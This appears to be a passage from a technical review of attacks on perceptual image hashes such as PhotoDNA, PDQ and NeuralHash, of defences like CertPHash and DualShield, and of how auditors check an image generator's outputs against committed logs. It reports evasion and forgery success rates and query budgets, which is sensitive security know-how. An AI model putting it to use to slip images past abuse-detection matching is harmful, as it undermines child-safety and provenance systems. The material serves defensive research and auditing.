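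The two results are compatible. A decoder can learn the common structure of product photographs, as it did with portraits. The teams also judged success differently. Madden and colleagues wanted a recognisable face, while the benchmark counted an inversion as successful if the thumbnail was closer to the right picture than to 4,999 others.

A hash can reveal information about a picture even when no face can be recognised from it. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel note that Struppek and colleagues could sort pictures into categories using only their NeuralHash hashes, with up to 52% success in some categories. Deryck and colleagues recovered rough shapes from PhotoDNA hashes, which they say disproves the designer's claim that the hash is irreversible. They used the function's known structure, whereas Madden and colleagues had only pairs of pictures and hashes to learn from.

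### The dispute over black-box robustness

Madden and colleagues argue that earlier studies exaggerated the danger by allowing too many queries or too much visible change, or by accepting too small a change in the hash as evasion. Their abstract describes PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash as robust to evasion. They attacked 100 ImageNet photographs, using at most 5,000 queries for each and seeing only the returned hashes. They limited the L2 change to 0.1 per pixel and counted an attack as evasion only if it changed at least 30% of the photograph's hash bits.

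The table gives the success rate of their most effective attack for each hash, at different required distances.

| Hash bits that must change | PhotoDNA | NeuralHash | PDQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 99% | 64% |
| 20% | 100% | 77% | 10% |
| 30% | 92% | 28% | 1% |
| 40% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

These figures contradict the abstract on PhotoDNA, which the attack evaded for 92% of pictures within the paper's own limits. The appendix claims only that PDQ and NeuralHash can count as robust, but NeuralHash's 28% failure rate is high. Only PDQ clearly resisted evasion at the required distance of 30%.

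The 92% may overstate evasion of a real PhotoDNA service because the team counted differing bits. PhotoDNA's output is a list of numbers, and services normally compare those numbers directly. A difference of 1 can change eight bits, as it does between 127 (01111111) and 128 (10000000), so an attack could change many bits while moving the hash only slightly on the scale that a service uses. Deryck and colleagues' near-100% result on PhotoDNA itself does not depend on counting bits.

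The choice of 30% explains much of the apparent robustness. Madden and colleagues chose it because most pairs of different pictures are at least that far apart, but an evader only needs to get past the service's threshold. For PDQ, 30% means at least 77 bits and 10% means at least 26. A service that accepts distances of up to 31 bits would fall between the first two rows of the table, so the same attack would succeed for between 10% and 64% of pictures.

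The limit on visible change explains less of the evasion results. Madden and colleagues allowed a typical change of 0.1 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, which is about 25 grey levels and gives a PSNR of 20 decibels. That is far more than the 2 to 16 levels in the soft-binding benchmark, so an overly tight limit does not explain their failure against PDQ.

Access matters more, as a comparison of the evasion tests on PDQ shows.

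| Test | Access | Limit on change | Distance required | Evaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madden and colleagues | Hash only, 5,000 queries | 0.1 per pixel | 77 bits | 1% |
| Jain and colleagues | Hash only, up to 8 million queries | 0.1 per pixel | 77 bits | 73% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Hash only | None fixed | 93 bits | 100% |
| Kazempourradi and colleagues | Full knowledge | 2 grey levels | Calibrated threshold | 22% |
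| Kazempourradi and colleagues | Full knowledge | 8 grey levels | Calibrated threshold | 97% |

According to Madden and colleagues, the first two tests had the same limit and required the same distance. The second allowed up to 1,600 times as many queries, which probably explains most of the gap, although the attack methods also differed. Zhang and colleagues counted optimisation rounds instead of queries. Their forgeries against PDQ took about four seconds per round, so each round may have involved many queries. Their figures are therefore not evidence that a few queries are enough.

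Madden and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the resistance they found. A black-box attacker estimates a slope by changing the picture slightly and dividing the change in the hash by the size of the step. The hash varies irregularly under small changes, and dividing by a small step amplifies this noise. With noise of 0.1 and a step of 0.001, the error in the estimate is about 100, far larger than the true slope. This explains why their attacks needed many queries, but an attacker with full knowledge can avoid the problem by calculating the slope before the rounding step. Some black-box attacks also succeed despite the noise, as theirs did against PhotoDNA.

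Whether 5,000 queries is a realistic limit depends on where the hash function runs. Madden and colleagues justify black-box access on the grounds that companies keep their hashes proprietary, but Facebook published the code for PDQ, and outsiders have extracted both PhotoDNA and NeuralHash. An attacker with a copy can query it as many times as their computing time allows. A service that hashes pictures on its own server does not normally return the hash, so an attacker who had only the server's replies would learn less from each query than in any of these tests.

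For forgery, the limit on visible change matters more. Madden and colleagues never forged a match at a distance of 10%, and for PDQ they failed even at 40%, or 102 bits. Zhang and colleagues succeeded every time at a stricter threshold of fewer than 92 bits, so the threshold cannot explain the disagreement. Madden and colleagues report that Prokos and colleagues' forgeries changed pictures by 0.42 per pixel for PDQ and 0.19 for PhotoDNA, well over the limit of 0.1. Zhang and colleagues set no limit. Madden and colleagues are therefore right that some reported forgeries visibly damaged the picture, but a reviewer who notices the damage may still not know that someone made the picture to match.

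They also claim that nobody had reported a successful forgery within 10%, but this applies only to black-box attacks. Struppek and colleagues had already produced identical NeuralHash codes with full access, and Deryck and colleagues have since done the same for PhotoDNA. Operators using either hash should assume that a capable attacker can forge a match.

The evidence on PDQ is less settled. The benchmark's 6% rate came from a simple attack, and Zhang and colleagues' 100% rate came at a threshold too loose for a large registry. A stronger attack at a calibrated threshold, with a fixed limit on visible change, could raise the rate well above 6%.

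## Strengthening hash matching against attack

Some defences restrict what an attacker can learn or try without changing the fingerprint, while others change how the system computes or compares fingerprints. The restrictions are easy to add, but most stop working once the fingerprinting method leaks.

### Secrecy, query limits and several hashes

Keeping the method secret forces an attacker to guess which hash is in use. In the soft-binding benchmark, changes designed against neural networks never evaded PDQ, while attacks aimed at PDQ usually did under the same perturbation limit. If the method leaks, the operator can switch to another hash only by recomputing every reference from the original pictures, which a service that received only hashes doesn't have. Secrecy also doesn't stop someone who can run the function from finding matches. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found their colliding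 portraits using only the outputs of NeuralHash and PhotoDNA.

A limit on queries relies on the hash changing irregularly, which makes slopes hard to estimate. *Assessing the Adversarial Security of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms* (2024), an earlier version of Madden and colleagues' paper, also credits these irregular changes for the resistance it found. The protection varies between hashes. *Double Down on Defense* reports black-box attacks with at most 1,500 queries, each returning the distance to the reference. Averaged over three limits on how much a picture could be changed, the attacks evaded a neural hash called ViT2Hash for 2% of pictures and SSCD for 73%. A service can also randomly flip some bits in the hashes it returns, but an attacker can average out this noise over nearly identical queries. Neither measure affects an attacker who runs their own copy of the hash.

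Running two unlike hashes, such as PDQ and SSCD, can make either evasion or forgery harder, depending on how the service combines their results. If a match with either hash counts, an evader has to defeat both, but a forger only has to match one. The false matches of both hashes also add up, so each threshold has to be stricter. If both hashes have to match, forgery becomes harder but evasion becomes easier, and the service loses the cropped copies that only SSCD finds. An attacker who knows both hashes can optimise against them together, or combine an edit that one doesn't tolerate with a perturbation against the other. The benchmark did not include joint attacks, and an operator should not multiply the attacks' separate success rates to estimate how often both hashes would fail.

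### A secret random projection

A secret projection protects the stored codes, not the matching decision. In the benchmark's 256-bit version of DINOv2-S, the operator generates the projection from a secret seed and accepts the lower detection rate reported earlier.

In return, the codes reveal less. In the inversion test, a decoder trained with a wrong key produced little more than the average of all pictures. Kazempourradi and colleagues caution that this does not rule out an attacker inverting the codes.

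An attacker with many pictures and their codes could try to recover the key. Each bit shows which side of a secret plane a known descriptor lies on, so finding the plane is an ordinary classification problem with 384 unknowns. Some thousands of examples should give a close estimate. A provenance service that publishes codes in manifests, next to the pictures they describe, supplies such examples. It would be safer to publish an arbitrary identifier and keep the code on the server.

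The key does not hinder evasion. An attacker with only the public network can rotate a descriptor by 60 degrees, which flips about a third of the projected bits on average, whatever the key. The benchmark's attacks evaded the projected codes both with and without the key. A leaked key therefore weakens only the protection against inversion.

### Evening out the weak bits

Random mixing can also make a hash harder to attack without any secret. Jiang, Sun and colleagues, in *RD-PHash*, found that a few of the frequency coefficients in PDQ and pHash are large while most lie close to the median, where a small change flips their bits. They multiply the list of coefficients z by a fixed random matrix R before rounding:

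z̃ = Rz, with RᵀR = I.

Because of the condition on R, mixing preserves the total energy, which is the sum of the squared coefficients. It also preserves the size of an attacker's change to the coefficients, so the defence does not work by scaling everything up.

Suppose the coefficients are 10, 1, −1 and 2. Their median is 1.5, and two of them are only 0.5 away from it. One possible matrix adds or subtracts all four coefficients and halves the result, giving 6, −3, 5 and −6. The sum of squares is still 106, but the median is now 1 and every value is at least 4 away from it. The attacker no longer has bits that are easy to flip, although the bit for the largest coefficient has become easier to flip than it was.

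In tests on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, this reduced the number of bits that attacks flipped by up to 71%, even when the attacker knew the matrix. If an attack previously flipped 100 of PDQ's 256 bits, a 71% reduction would leave 29, which still counts as a match under a threshold of 31. A smaller reduction might not prevent evasion. *RDPHash Slides*, a presentation of the work, lists a formal guarantee and an extension to neural hashes as future plans.

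### Adversarial training

Retraining a neural hash can make it less sensitive to chosen changes. In adversarial training, the developers attack the current network at each step, then adjust its weights θ so that the attacked picture still gets the right hash y. The aim is to

minimise over θ: E[ max over δ of D( f_θ(x + δ), y ) ], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The attack only approximates the maximum inside the brackets, so the network can remain weak against attacks that the developers did not run.

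Singhi, Gupta and Struppek used this training for *DINOHash* (2025), which turns DINOv2 features into a 96-bit hash for recognising AI-generated images. In the soft-binding benchmark it detected 23.7% of ordinary copies, less than half as many as the 256-bit projection of DINOv2-S. The shorter code probably accounts for part of the gap. White-box attacks in *Double Down on Defense* evaded DINOHash for every picture tested, but the changes were large enough to see. These tests do not show how well its training works against smaller changes. The developers describe the software as open source, but Kazempourradi and colleagues found no licence for the code or the weights, which rules out commercial use for now.

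### CertPHash and verified bounds

*CertPHash* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the attack in the training loop with a calculated bound. A verifier takes the range of values each pixel may have and calculates, layer by layer, a range that must contain the network's output. If every output in that range is within the matching threshold of the original hash, no permitted change can evade the match.

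The calculated range always contains every possible output, but it may be much too wide. Suppose a pixel can be anywhere from 99 to 101. One neuron doubles it, giving 198 to 202, and so does another. A third neuron subtracts one result from the other, so its true output is always 0. A calculation that treats the two ranges separately gives −4 to 4. Over many layers, this excess grows until the verifier can't prove anything. Tighter methods track how each value depends on the input, so in this example the two results would cancel.

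CertPHash therefore trains a network for which the bounds stay narrow. The network learns to imitate the output of an existing hash, such as PhotoDNA or PDQ, and its loss has three parts:

L = L_evasion + λ · L_collision + μ · L_func.

L_evasion is an upper bound on how far a permitted change to a picture can move the output from the right hash. L_collision penalises different pictures whose outputs might come within the threshold of each other. L_func keeps the ranges stable while the developers gradually increase the permitted change, and no longer applies after that.

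The table shows the share of 10,000 COCO photographs for which the verifier proved evasion impossible. The networks imitated PhotoDNA. The adversarial and CertPHash versions were both trained with changes of up to 8 grey levels.

| Training | 1 grey level | 2 grey levels | 4 grey levels | 8 grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.4% | 57.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 99.96% | 97.4% | 40.7% | 0.01% |
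| CertPHash | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A low figure means only that the proof failed, so Yang and colleagues also attacked the networks, with an L2 limit equivalent to a typical change of about 8.5 grey levels. The attacks evaded the ordinary network for 89% of pictures, the adversarially trained network for 69% and CertPHash for 1%. Forgery attacks with larger changes succeeded 22% of the time against the adversarially trained network and 19% against CertPHash.

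The photographs were only 64 by 64 pixels, and the thresholds came from earlier attack research. For PDQ the threshold was 90 bits, which is too loose for a large registry and makes resistance to evasion easier to prove. The guarantee against forgery is even narrower, because Yang and colleagues could calculate it only for handwritten digits and a four-layer network, where they certified 95.4% of the images. The calculation covered only pictures within 96 grey levels of each reference at every pixel, which excludes a forger who starts from a very different picture.

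### What the bounds cost in accuracy

Yang and colleagues report that CertPHash handled ordinary edits better than the hashes it imitates. Its average ROC-AUC across 16 kinds of edit was 0.98, compared with 0.92 for PDQ and 0.93 for PhotoDNA. ROC-AUC is the probability that a true copy is closer to its original than an unrelated picture is. But a high average is a poor guide to false matches in a large registry.

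Jiang and colleagues later found a serious problem with the version of CertPHash that imitates PDQ, which is that its bits vary much less between pictures than PDQ's do. They measured each bit's entropy, which is 1 if the bit takes both values equally often and 0 if it never changes. The average was 1.00 for PDQ but only 0.43 for CertPHash trained at 8 grey levels. If every CertPHash bit had that average entropy, each would take its more common value in about 91% of pictures, and two unrelated pictures would differ in only about 16% of their bits.

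This probably explains a result in *Double Down on Defense*, where CertPHash's PDQ version matched all 2,000 pairs of unrelated pictures at a threshold of 20% of the bits. Nobody can evade a hash that matches everything, so its perfect resistance at that threshold is worthless. The PhotoDNA version matched 5.9% of unrelated pairs, still far too many for a large registry. The two papers reporting these problems share several authors, who propose competing defences, but their measurements are consistent.

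Training CertPHash on COCO took about five times as long as ordinary training and slightly less time than adversarial training. Once trained, it takes no more compute to run than an ordinary network of the same size.

### DualShield

*Double Down on Defense* proposes DualShield, a defence that works with an existing neural hash and needs no retraining. It uses a technique called randomized smoothing, which replaces the single comparison between query and reference with many noisy ones. For each comparison, the program adds fresh random noise to both pictures, hashes them and checks whether they match. The majority result is final. The noise has a standard deviation σ of 0.10 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, or about 25 grey levels.

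An attacker's change of L2 size d shifts the cloud of noisy queries by d. If a share p of the noisy comparisons matched before the attack, the share afterwards is at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, as in the limits on watermark detectors. The match survives as long as this share stays above one half, which is certain for any d below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p̲).

Here p̲ is a lower confidence bound on p, which the program can only estimate from a sample. DualShield uses 100 noisy comparisons to decide whether the pictures match and 5,000 more to calculate p̲ with 99.9% confidence. If 4,500 of the 5,000 match, p̲ is about 0.886 and R is about 0.12. The guarantee covers every added change smaller than R, however the attacker found it.

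The other half of DualShield, called hardening, alters the reference picture before its owner publishes it. An optimiser changes each colour value by up to 16 grey levels, so that noisy and attacked copies still match the picture and unrelated pictures do not. The service registers the hardened version, and an attacker who downloads the published picture has to start from that version too. *Active Image Indexing* (Fernandez et al., 2022) had earlier altered pictures before release so that a search would find them more reliably after ordinary edits. DualShield uses the same idea against deliberate evasion.

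### How well DualShield worked

The developers tested each of eight neural hashes on 300 pairs of images from ImageNet, COCO and a set of AI-generated images. The white-box attacker knew the hash, the threshold and the defence, and followed gradients for up to 300 steps from three random starting points. The black-box attacker estimated gradients from at most 1,500 queries. The table gives the share of evasion attempts that succeeded, averaged over the eight hashes.

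| Attack | No defence | Noisy comparisons | Noisy comparisons and hardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box, L2 limit 40 | 95.9% | 25.5% | 0.1% |
| White-box, L2 limit 90 | 99.9% | 45.1% | 4.6% |
| White-box, L2 limit 180 | 100% | 60.8% | 30.8% |
| White-box, average | 98.6% | 43.8% | 11.8% |
| Black-box, average | 20.6% | 18.0% | 1.3% |

The pictures were 512 by 512 pixels in colour, with values from 0 to 1, so the three limits correspond to typical changes of about 12, 26 and 52 grey levels. All of these are visible, and the largest ruins the picture. Leaving out the CertPHash version that matches everything raises the final white-box average only to 13.5%. However, results differed widely between hashes. At the highest limit, attacks still evaded the defended hash SimDINO for 98% of pairs and NeuralHash for 60%.

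A stronger attack might succeed more often. Attacks on randomised defences usually average the gradient over many samples of the defence's noise. The published description of the white-box attack doesn't mention this step, only that the developers tested the finished pictures with fresh noise. The black-box attack needed at least 32 queries for each gradient estimate, so it was limited to fewer than 50 steps.

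DualShield also made some hashes much worse at recognising copies with ordinary edits. When images were cropped to 90% of each side, SSCD missed 2% of copies without DualShield and 79% with it. When they were rotated by 2 degrees, the miss rate rose from 1% to 69%. An attacker could therefore often evade this version of SSCD with a simple crop or rotation, without using gradients. DINOHash was affected much less, missing 6% of the cropped copies and 12% of the rotated ones with DualShield.

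Hardening can also visibly change a picture. The similarity measure SSIM between original and hardened pictures averaged 0.99 for CertPHash's PDQ version but 0.70 for DINOHash, whose developers acknowledge visible differences in texture. Measured by LPIPS, hardening for DINOHash altered the pictures more than the smallest white-box attack on the undefended hash did (0.27 compared with 0.21). A publisher can reduce the strength of the hardening, but this also reduces the protection.

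False matches stayed rare for most hashes, but the test used only 2,000 pairs drawn from 100 pictures, too few to estimate the rates a large registry needs. The developers did not test forgery. Hardening also requires control over an image's first release, so it suits a photographer or a news agency, but not a service searching for abuse images that already circulate.

The noisy comparisons are slow to run across a large registry. Each decision takes 100 comparisons, which require 200 hash calculations, or about 0.4 seconds at the 2 milliseconds per picture that DINOv2-S takes in the soft-binding benchmark. The certificate takes another 20 seconds. A service would probably use an ordinary search to select a few candidates first, but an attacker could then evade that search instead. The published tests do not cover this case because they compare given pairs.

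### What a certified radius of 0.3 means

The certified radius averages 0.299 across the eight hashes and is nearly the same for each because the test could not produce a larger value. If all 5,000 noisy comparisons match, p̲ is 0.9986 and R is 0.2993, the value reported for seven of the eight hashes. The radius therefore shows that almost every comparison matched, but not which hash is most robust.

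A 512 by 512 pixel colour picture has 786,432 values. An L2 change of 0.3, the certified radius, would alter each value by 0.09 grey levels if spread evenly. Saved pictures contain only whole grey levels, so an attacker within this radius could change at most about 5,850 values, or 0.7% of them, by one level each. Changing every value by 2 levels gives an L2 norm of 7.0, more than 20 times the certified radius. For a 224 by 224 pixel picture, a radius of 0.3 would allow 0.2 grey levels per value, and changing every value by 2 levels would give a norm of 3.0.

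The certificate thus rules out only changes far smaller than those in the attacks described earlier. Even mild compression that leaves a PSNR of 40 decibels changes the image by a norm of about 8.9. Using 50,000 comparisons would raise the maximum radius only to about 0.36. More noise would help in principle, but certifying a norm of 7 with 5,000 comparisons would take a standard deviation of about 590 grey levels, more than twice the brightness range. The low success rates at L2 limits of 40 and 90 therefore have only experimental support. The certificate doesn't cover crops or rotations.

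### Proofs for Hamming distance

Cryptographers have proved much stronger guarantees for a simpler kind of similarity. A property-preserving hash compresses two inputs so that a program can tell from the hashes alone whether the inputs have some property, such as differing in at most t bits. *Adversarially Robust Property-Preserving Hash Functions* (Boyle, LaVigne and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) required the answer to be right even if an attacker knows the function and chooses both inputs. It constructed such hashes for inputs that are either clearly close or clearly far apart in Hamming distance. Fleischhacker and Simkin (2021) and Holmgren and colleagues (2022) extended this to an exact limit t.

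Without a further check, an attacker can make strings that differ in several positions appear to differ in only one. For example, a seven-bit string can be hashed by taking the exclusive-or of the positions that contain a 1, written in binary. If two strings differ only at position 5, the exclusive-or of their hashes is 101, which is 5. But if they differ at positions 1, 2 and 4, the result is 111, so they appear to differ only at position 7. A robust construction adds a cryptographic check that the supposed difference turns one string into the other. To get a false difference past this check, the attacker would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe to be infeasible, such as finding a collision in a cryptographic hash.

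These proofs don't carry over to pictures because Hamming distance doesn't measure what people see. Raising every colour value by one grey level is invisible, but it changes at least one of the eight bits in each value, so at least 12.5% of the picture's bits differ. Replacing a face that covers 1% of the picture changes at most 1% of the bits. A property-preserving hash of the raw pixels would correctly show that the picture with the new face is closer to the original in Hamming distance than the brightened one.

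Applying the construction to PDQ codes instead of pixels doesn't help either. It would guarantee that two codes are compared correctly, but an evader has already moved the picture's code beyond the threshold, so a correct comparison would find no match. A comparable proof for images would need an exact definition of when two pictures look the same to a person, which nobody has.

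## Checking a deployed system's outputs against audited records

An auditor can check an image generator by comparing the pictures it gives users with an audited record, meaning references that the auditor or the operator fixed earlier. A single comparison can show that a picture closely resembles a recorded output, and many comparisons can be used to estimate the share of outputs that the operator recorded. Both results depend on how the operator made the records, because a fingerprint of the wrong file, or a log that the operator can rewrite, makes every later check against it unreliable.

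### Making the record

The operator should record each output as it leaves the system, after any watermarking, resizing and compression. Each log entry needs a SHA-256 hash of the file, a fingerprint, the watermark's payload, the time, and the versions of the model and the fingerprinting software. Someone also has to keep the file itself if reviewers will need to look for small edits later.

The SHA-256 hash identifies the recorded file itself, while the fingerprint also finds recompressed or edited copies. A hash of the decoded pixels also helps, because removing a file's metadata changes its bytes but not its pixels. But two programs can decode the same JPEG to slightly different pixel values, so the log should name the decoder.

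A signature on each entry shows who made it, but an operator who holds the signing key can sign a second version of the log later. A commitment makes such rewriting detectable. The operator hashes every entry, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single value remains, called the Merkle root. Changing, adding or removing an entry changes the root, so an auditor who receives the root every hour can detect later changes to that hour's entries. The operator can prove that an entry is in a log of a million by showing only 20 other hashes, because 2²⁰ is just over a million.

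A commitment doesn't stop the operator from leaving an output out before computing the root. The auditor has to test for omissions from outside.

The computing cost of fingerprinting is low enough to record every output. Kazempourradi and colleagues estimate that fingerprinting a million images on a rented cloud machine costs about $1.29 with PDQ and $0.66 with DINOv2-S, not counting file decoding.

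### Fingerprinting the marked file

A watermark changes the image, so it can also change the fingerprint. Kazempourradi and colleagues marked registered photographs with TrustMark and compared each result with its unmarked original. For 62.0% of the photographs, the ISCC image code moved past its match threshold, even without any compression or attack. The same happened for 17.7% of photographs with SSCD, 5.7% with DINOv2-S and 0.3% with PDQ.

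The team attributes the ISCC result to the code's border trimming, which a faint mark in a white margin can disrupt. The effect may be smaller on images that fill the frame.

ISCC found 47% of altered copies when the fingerprints on file came from the watermarked photographs, but only 19% when they came from the unmarked originals. An operator should therefore add the watermark first and compute the fingerprint from the result. The operator should hash the whole file last, after attaching the signed manifest, because the manifest changes the file's bytes.

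### Getting the same result on every machine

An operator and an auditor can get different results from the same file. Earlier sections described two hashes that varied between processors and a watermark decoder that gave different bits on Intel-type and ARM machines. Kazempourradi and colleagues traced the decoder's problem to one step, the conversion of brightness and colour-difference values to red, green and blue. Both machines decompressed the marked videos to identical values but converted them slightly differently.

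To confirm this, the team saved the converted frames from each machine and decoded both sets on both machines. Given the same frames, the decoders' raw outputs differed by at most 0.00003. When one machine received frames that the other had converted, its outputs changed by up to 0.92, and up to 2 of the 256 payload bits flipped.

A test that accepts 167 matching bits out of 256 still passes with two wrong bits, but a lookup that needs the whole payload fails. Before an audit starts, both sides should process a fixed set of test files and compare the results. They should also agree on one implementation of the colour conversion.

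### Using a watermark and a fingerprint together

A log that holds both payloads and fingerprints gives the auditor two ways to find an entry. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested both methods on altered copies of marked photographs. TrustMark alone returned the correct payload for 62% of the copies. The table gives the results for each fingerprint alone and for the copies that at least one of the two methods identified.

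| Fingerprint | Fingerprint alone | TrustMark or fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| ISC21 winner | 76% | 78% |
| SSCD | 68% | 72% |
| DINOv2-S | 61% | 69% |
| DINOv2-S reduced to 256 bits | 51% | 66% |
| PDQ | 49% | 64% |
| ISCC, 64 bits | 47% | 66% |

TrustMark and DINOv2-S together found 69% of copies. If they failed independently, both would miss 0.38 × 0.39, or 15%, of copies, and together they would find 85%. The actual figure is lower because they often fail on the same copies. Both failed on large crops, rotations of 15 degrees or more, screenshots, and copies placed on another photograph. TrustMark was more robust to noise, added text and changes of perspective, while DINOv2-S was more robust to padding, skew and a 5-degree rotation.

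Adding a fingerprint to a watermark helped more for audio than for video. AudioSeal returned the right payload for 24% of altered recordings, Chromaprint identified 67%, and together they covered 71%. Video Seal passed an expected-payload test for 92% of altered clips, and adding a fingerprint did not change that figure. The video test starts from a known payload, so it does not show that a service could find an unknown clip's entry.

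These combined rates add up the successes of two separate methods. The team did not build a service that had to choose between the methods when they disagreed. TrustMark's decoder also reported a valid payload for 2.71% of 18,000 queries from unmarked, unregistered images, so the auditor has to check each payload against the log. If an operator has issued a million random payloads out of the 2⁶¹ possible ones, the chance that a random wrong payload appears in the log is less than one in a trillion.

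If the watermark's payload matches one log entry and the fingerprint matches another, someone may have copied the watermark onto a different picture or combined two outputs.

### Collecting outputs and reviewing the results

The most reliable sample comes from requests that the auditor makes through ordinary accounts, at varied times and places. The auditor then knows where each file came from and has it exactly as the system delivered it. The operator must not be able to recognise these accounts, because it could treat their requests differently. The operator should also hand over the period's Merkle root before it learns which outputs the auditor has collected, so that it can't add missing entries for them.

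The auditor may also need copies of outputs from social networks and news sites, for instance to check outputs that predate the audit or were made for customers whose service the auditor can't use. Platforms have usually recompressed these copies, so their exact hashes rarely match the recorded ones. A copy's origin is also uncertain unless a user can show where it came from.

The auditor sets the thresholds before looking at either sample, using the calibration procedure described earlier. Files with an exact match need no further comparison. If only the fingerprint matches, a reviewer aligns the picture with the recorded file and looks for edits. A fingerprint-only match is suspicious in the directly collected sample, because no platform has processed the file. If nothing matches, the reviewer can use keypoints to search for fragments and ask the operator for the entry made at the time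 of the request.

Reviewers of audio and video first have to find the matching passage. In the soft-binding benchmark, Chromaprint placed 98.9% of short excerpts and re-recordings within half a second of their true position. Reviewers should examine a sample of the fingerprint matches as well as the failures, because recorded content will still match after an operator makes small changes to it.

### Users, outsiders and operators

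Three kinds of adversary have reason to interfere with the comparison, and they need different countermeasures.

A user who wants to hide that a picture came from the system can delete the manifest, remove the watermark or alter the picture until its fingerprint no longer matches. Earlier sections showed that each of these is often feasible. The resulting missed match makes the log look less complete than it is. An auditor who collects files directly from the system avoids this problem, because no user has handled them.

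An outsider who wants to blame the system for a picture it never made needs a forgery, such as a copied watermark or a picture altered to match a recorded fingerprint. The outsider can't add an entry to a log that the operator has already committed to, so the forged picture has to match an existing entry. A reviewer who compares it with the recorded file will see that they differ. The forgery is more likely to succeed if the log holds only fingerprints, because the reviewer has no file to compare it with.

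The operator may want to serve something other than what it recorded. It knows the fingerprinting method and the threshold, but it often needs no special perturbation because fingerprints tolerate small edits. For example, it could record a harmless version of an advertisement and serve one with a different price. An auditor can detect the substitution by comparing exact hashes, if the served file was collected directly, or by comparing pixels with the recorded file. A stricter fingerprint threshold is not enough, because a small edit can change the meaning.

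The operator also controls the watermark encoder, so it can give an unrecorded picture the same payload as a recorded one. A watermark lookup on the unrecorded picture then returns the genuine log entry for the recorded picture.

### Estimating how much the log covers

Suppose an auditor has a sample of circulating pictures that are known to come from the system. Let c be the share of them with a log entry, which is the log's coverage. The auditor can't observe c directly, because some recorded pictures fail to match and some unrecorded ones match by mistake. If d is the detection rate for recorded pictures and f the false-match rate for unrecorded ones, the share m of the sample that matches should be

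m = c · d + (1 − c) · f.

Solving for coverage gives

c = (m − f) / (d − f).

The auditor measures d on controls, which are outputs known to be in the log, altered in the same ways as the circulating copies. The rate f comes from similar pictures known not to be in the log. If 60% of the sample matches, d is 69% and f is 1%, the estimate is

c = (0.60 − 0.01) / (0.69 − 0.01) = 0.868,

or about 87%. Without the correction, the auditor would conclude that 40% of the outputs were missing from the log. The estimate puts the missing share at 13%.

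The sampling errors in the three measured rates combine in the coverage estimate. With 500 independent pictures each for the sample, the controls and the negatives, the 95% interval for coverage is about 79% to 95%. Several copies of the same output do not count as independent pictures.

An unsuitable set of controls can cause a larger error than sampling. The 69% in this example is the combined rate for TrustMark and DINOv2-S on the benchmark's mix of alterations, which includes many crops and rotations. If most of the circulating pictures had only been recompressed, d might be 95%, and the same 60% match rate would imply coverage of only 63%. An estimate above 100% suggests that the controls were altered more heavily than the sample.

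The auditor also has to measure the false-match rate on the generator's own outputs. Many users ask for similar things, so these outputs may include near-copies that ordinary photographs do not. The rate also rises as the log grows, as it does with any registry, so the auditor has to use the current log.

The calculation is much simpler if the auditor collects files directly, saves them exactly as delivered, and compares their SHA-256 hashes. Then d is 100% and f is practically zero, so the share of files that match is the coverage. If all 500 files in a sample match, the upper 95% limit for the share missing from the log is about 0.7%. This result applies only to the kinds of request the auditor made.

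### How deliberate changes break the estimate

The formula assumes that recorded outputs in circulation match as often as the controls do, and unrecorded ones as rarely as the negatives. Deliberate changes break both assumptions. Suppose someone has altered a share a of the recorded outputs so that they match no more often than unrecorded ones. Suppose also that someone has altered a share b of the unrecorded outputs so that they match as often as genuine copies. The formula then gives

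estimated coverage = c · (1 − a) + (1 − c) · b.

The auditor sees only the total. All three cases in the table produce 60% matches and an estimate of 87%.

| True coverage | Recorded outputs altered to evade | Unrecorded outputs altered to match |
|---|---|---|
| 87% | 0% | 0% |
| 100% | 13% | 0% |
| 70% | 0% | 56% |

In the second case the operator recorded everything, and users hid some of the pictures. In the third, the operator left out almost a third of its outputs and disguised more than half of those. A larger sample would not help the auditor tell the cases apart, because it would only measure the same 60% more precisely.

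The auditor can calculate a range for true coverage by assuming limits on a and b. If each is at most 10%, true coverage lies between 85% and 96%, before allowing for sampling error. The limits must come from other evidence, such as a comparison with directly collected files.

Omissions can also be selective. If 5% of outputs are harmful and the operator records none of them but 91.5% of the others, overall coverage is still 87%. An auditor who cares about harmful outputs needs to sample them separately and estimate their coverage from that sample, with controls from the same category.

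### Linking an output to a model

Even complete coverage would not show which model produced an output, because the operator writes the model's name into the log and could run a cheaper or less restricted model under that name. A watermark doesn't identify the model either, because an operator can use one encoder for several models. A watermark in text may also mean only that a model edited it. Nemecek and colleagues, in their study of text watermarks, report that Anthropic has acknowledged that human writing edited by its model also carries the watermark.

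For text, an operator can store everything its model writes and use retrieval to find stored passages with similar meaning. Krishna and colleagues (2023) tested this method on 15 million generated texts and detected between 80% and 97% of paraphrased outputs, while wrongly matching 1% of human-written texts. Retrieval can show that a text resembles a stored one, but the store can be incomplete in the same ways as an image log, and keeping every conversation raises privacy problems.

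Activation hashing is meant to show which model ran. Activations are the numbers a neural network computes between its input and its output. With TOPLOC, a method published in 2025, the operator stores a compact code of the largest activations in the model's last layer. A verifier runs the same text through the claimed model and checks whether the activations match, allowing for small rounding differences between machines. The verifier needs the prompt and the model's weights, so an outsider can't check a closed model this way. The verifier can also check only outputs that the operator supplied codes for.

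PP-Mark, a watermark that Ko and Kim designed for image generators, comes with a zero-knowledge proof that anyone can check without learning the operator's secret key. The proof shows that the operator derived the watermark pattern from that key and the stated prompt, seed and model name. It does not cover the image generation, so it cannot confirm that the named model produced the image.

The receipt contains a SHA-256 hash of the picture's pixels, computed in a standard form. Ko and Kim chose an exact hash so that nobody can transfer a receipt to another picture. With a perceptual hash, a forger could build a different picture with the same hash and present it with a genuine receipt. However, even light compression of a copy invalidates the receipt for that copy. The verifier can still measure the watermark's strength in a compressed copy, but this weaker check assumes that the operator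 embedded the watermark honestly.

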